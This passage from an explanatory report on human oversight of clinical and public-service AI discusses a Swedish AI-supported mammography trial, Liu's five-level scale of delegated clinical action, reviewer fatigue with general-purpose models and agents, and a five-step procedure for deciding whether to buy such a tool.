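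Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in a discussion, communities would have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and use AI would take on more of the liability.

### Why the remedies conflict

Price would let some tools work with less supervision, while Abulibdeh and colleagues would involve more people. A clinic without a specialist can't hold the discussion they recommend, and in a busy hospital that discussion may take longer than working without the tool. Green's public approval process could also delay a tool that Price would like in poorly served areas.

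The disagreement is partly about different kinds of decision. A laboratory test can show whether a skin lesion is precancerous, but the right length for a prison sentence also depends on what is fair. Under Green's table, a well-tested algorithm could do most of the diagnosis but not most of the sentencing.

Removing the reviewer also makes looking for errors more important. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), Price warns that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that routine reporting doesn't cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups. A hospital that follows Price's long-term plan would need to check samples of cases from each patient group instead of waiting for complaints.

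### What reviewers still contribute

Reviewers may have information the software lacks. A doctor might know, for example, that a patient can't read and needs a phone call instead of a letter. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues compare the clinician to a pilot in command and the AI to a copilot. They cite a large survey across several countries in which patients preferred clinicians to lead when AI helped with a diagnosis.

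Another argument for human review is that someone should have to answer for a decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision, and get mistakes corrected. This is a good reason to have a named person and a working appeal process, but it doesn't require someone to check every output. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also wants people involved in designing and governing AI, not just in approving its recommendations.

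Human review sometimes works. In a study Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Human review also removed most of the serious errors from the speech-recognition notes described earlier. But *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) points out that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. Those tasks are only part of a doctor's work, but the finding shows that adding a reviewer can make results worse.

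### A trial that changed the radiologists' job

A Swedish breast screening trial compared two complete procedures for reading mammograms. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

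About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). Radiologists would therefore do about 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200, or 45% fewer, and the measured reduction was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

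| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if this number was no more than 20% higher. It was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The arrangement therefore passed, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced these cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

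The researchers counted the cancers that the AI and radiologists together found and missed, so a buyer can use these results without knowing how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, goes further towards Price's position. In that study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 93% to 104%.

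The Swedish results may not apply to every version of the software. On Norwegian mammograms, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. An update could therefore change which women get a second reader. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that getting started mainly means connecting the AI to existing computer systems. The NHS chest imaging programme suggests this can take much longer than planned.

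The invented hospital could similarly have a doctor check every draft and a pharmacist also check those for patients taking many medicines. It would need to test this arrangement before relying on it, because nobody knows whether the number of medicines reliably predicts where the tool makes mistakes.

### When software prepares or carries out an action

AI can now either prepare an order for a doctor to approve or carry out several steps by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale. The examples here are for the invented hospital.

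| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provides information | Shows the patient's latest blood test |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends something | Suggests a follow-up appointment |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Fills in the booking and waits for the doctor |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | Books routine appointments by itself |
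| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Monitors patients at home and changes their appointments as their condition changes |

The level applies to one task in one workflow, so one product can have several levels. Liu emphasises the boundaries at A2, where the software starts preparing actions that can be carried out, and A3, where it no longer needs a person's approval for each action. Moving up is optional, and Liu thinks A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

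Liu proposes that hospitals record what the software may do and under what conditions, and give it only as much authority as the local evidence supports. If those conditions stop holding, the hospital would lower the software's level of authority or suspend the action. Ong and colleagues describe a similar rule for pilots, who reduce automation step by step when they no longer understand what it is doing. Researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same task to the same level on Liu's scale.

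The scale is useful for spotting unintended changes. The discharge summary tool is at A2 because a doctor must sign each draft before the software sends it. If a technician adds a timer that sends unsigned drafts, the tool moves to A3. If a doctor signs after three seconds, the tool is still nominally at A2, but Liu's definition requires informed approval, and three seconds is too short for that.

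### Checking that amounts to redoing the work

General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, can attempt almost any task described in words. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that people can't usefully review much of what such AI writes. Older, narrower AI might give an official a risk score to consider alongside other facts about the case, whereas general-purpose AI writes the whole analysis. To find an error, the official must already know the right analysis or produce it themselves, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

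This claim is too strong for some kinds of error. A doctor can check a dose against the medication chart without rewriting the summary. But to check whether the draft omits an important event, the doctor may have to read the whole record, which is much of the work of writing a summary. Four minutes may be plenty of time to check a dose but far too short to look for omissions.

Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where they can do the job. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it properly for specific policing tasks. They also warn that a tool with a narrow purpose may still run on a general-purpose model, so a buyer should ask the seller which model it uses.

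AI agents carry out a series of steps with little human direction, which gives reviewers more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them. They expect repeated approval requests to cause fatigue, much as alerts do, and they expect reviewers' skills to fade. The problem could get worse if developers train later systems on careless approvals.

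Suppose an agent at the invented hospital takes 12 steps to arrange each patient's discharge. With 200 patients a day, doctors would have to approve 2,400 steps, which would take 20 hours at 30 seconds each. If the agent asked only about the two steps hardest to undo, doctors could spend two minutes on each and finish in 800 minutes, or about 13 hours. That is still as long as they now spend checking all the drafts.

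Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human reviewers and help them. They propose that developers add deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and that employers rotate staff and make sure they practise their skills. These measures would reduce the promised savings.

### Reducing the number of errors to catch

A hospital can sometimes make review easier by preventing errors. When there are fewer errors, reviewers can catch a smaller share of them and still miss no more than one a day, the limit the hypothetical hospital can accept. Suppose the tool's ten errors are split evenly among diagnoses, medicines, doses, allergies and follow-up plans.

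| What the hospital does | Tool's errors per day | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool as planned | 10 | 90% |
| Has ordinary software copy medicines, doses and allergies from the record | 4 | 75% |
| Also has doctors write the follow-up plan | 2 | 50% |

Doctors who catch 42% of errors still fall short in the last row, but by much less. The hospital would have to test them again, because they might catch wrong diagnoses at a different rate than errors in general. It should also count mistakes in the copied records and in the plans that doctors write. By this point, the tool may save too little time to be worth buying.

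### Choosing what to do

*Balancing Innovation and Control* suggests that the amount of human oversight should depend on how much an error could harm the patient. A buyer can combine that with its test results in five steps:

1. **Work out what an error would cost.** Follow the output to everyone who uses it. Relins and Birks point out that a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection.
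2. **Ask whether someone could undo the error in time.** A wrongly booked appointment is usually easy to change, but a patient may take a wrong dose the same day. If an error could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, the software shouldn't act until a check that has passed its test is complete.
3. **Compare the measured catch rate with the required one.** If reviewers meet it, keep the review and continue testing it. If they don't, fix the cause and test once more.
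4. **If they fail again, try the alternatives.** Narrow the tool, prevent some of the errors, or delay the action so that someone else can check it. Then recalculate the required catch rate and test the new arrangement.
5. **If that fails too, compare the tool alone with the current service.** Use it without checking each case only if it does at least as well for every group of patients, the law allows it, and someone can correct its errors before they cause serious harm. Keep checking random samples. Otherwise, don't buy it.

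In the second step, the buyer should count an error as reversible only if someone is likely to notice it. For example, if few people appeal when a benefits office refuses their claims, the office should treat most wrong refusals as permanent.
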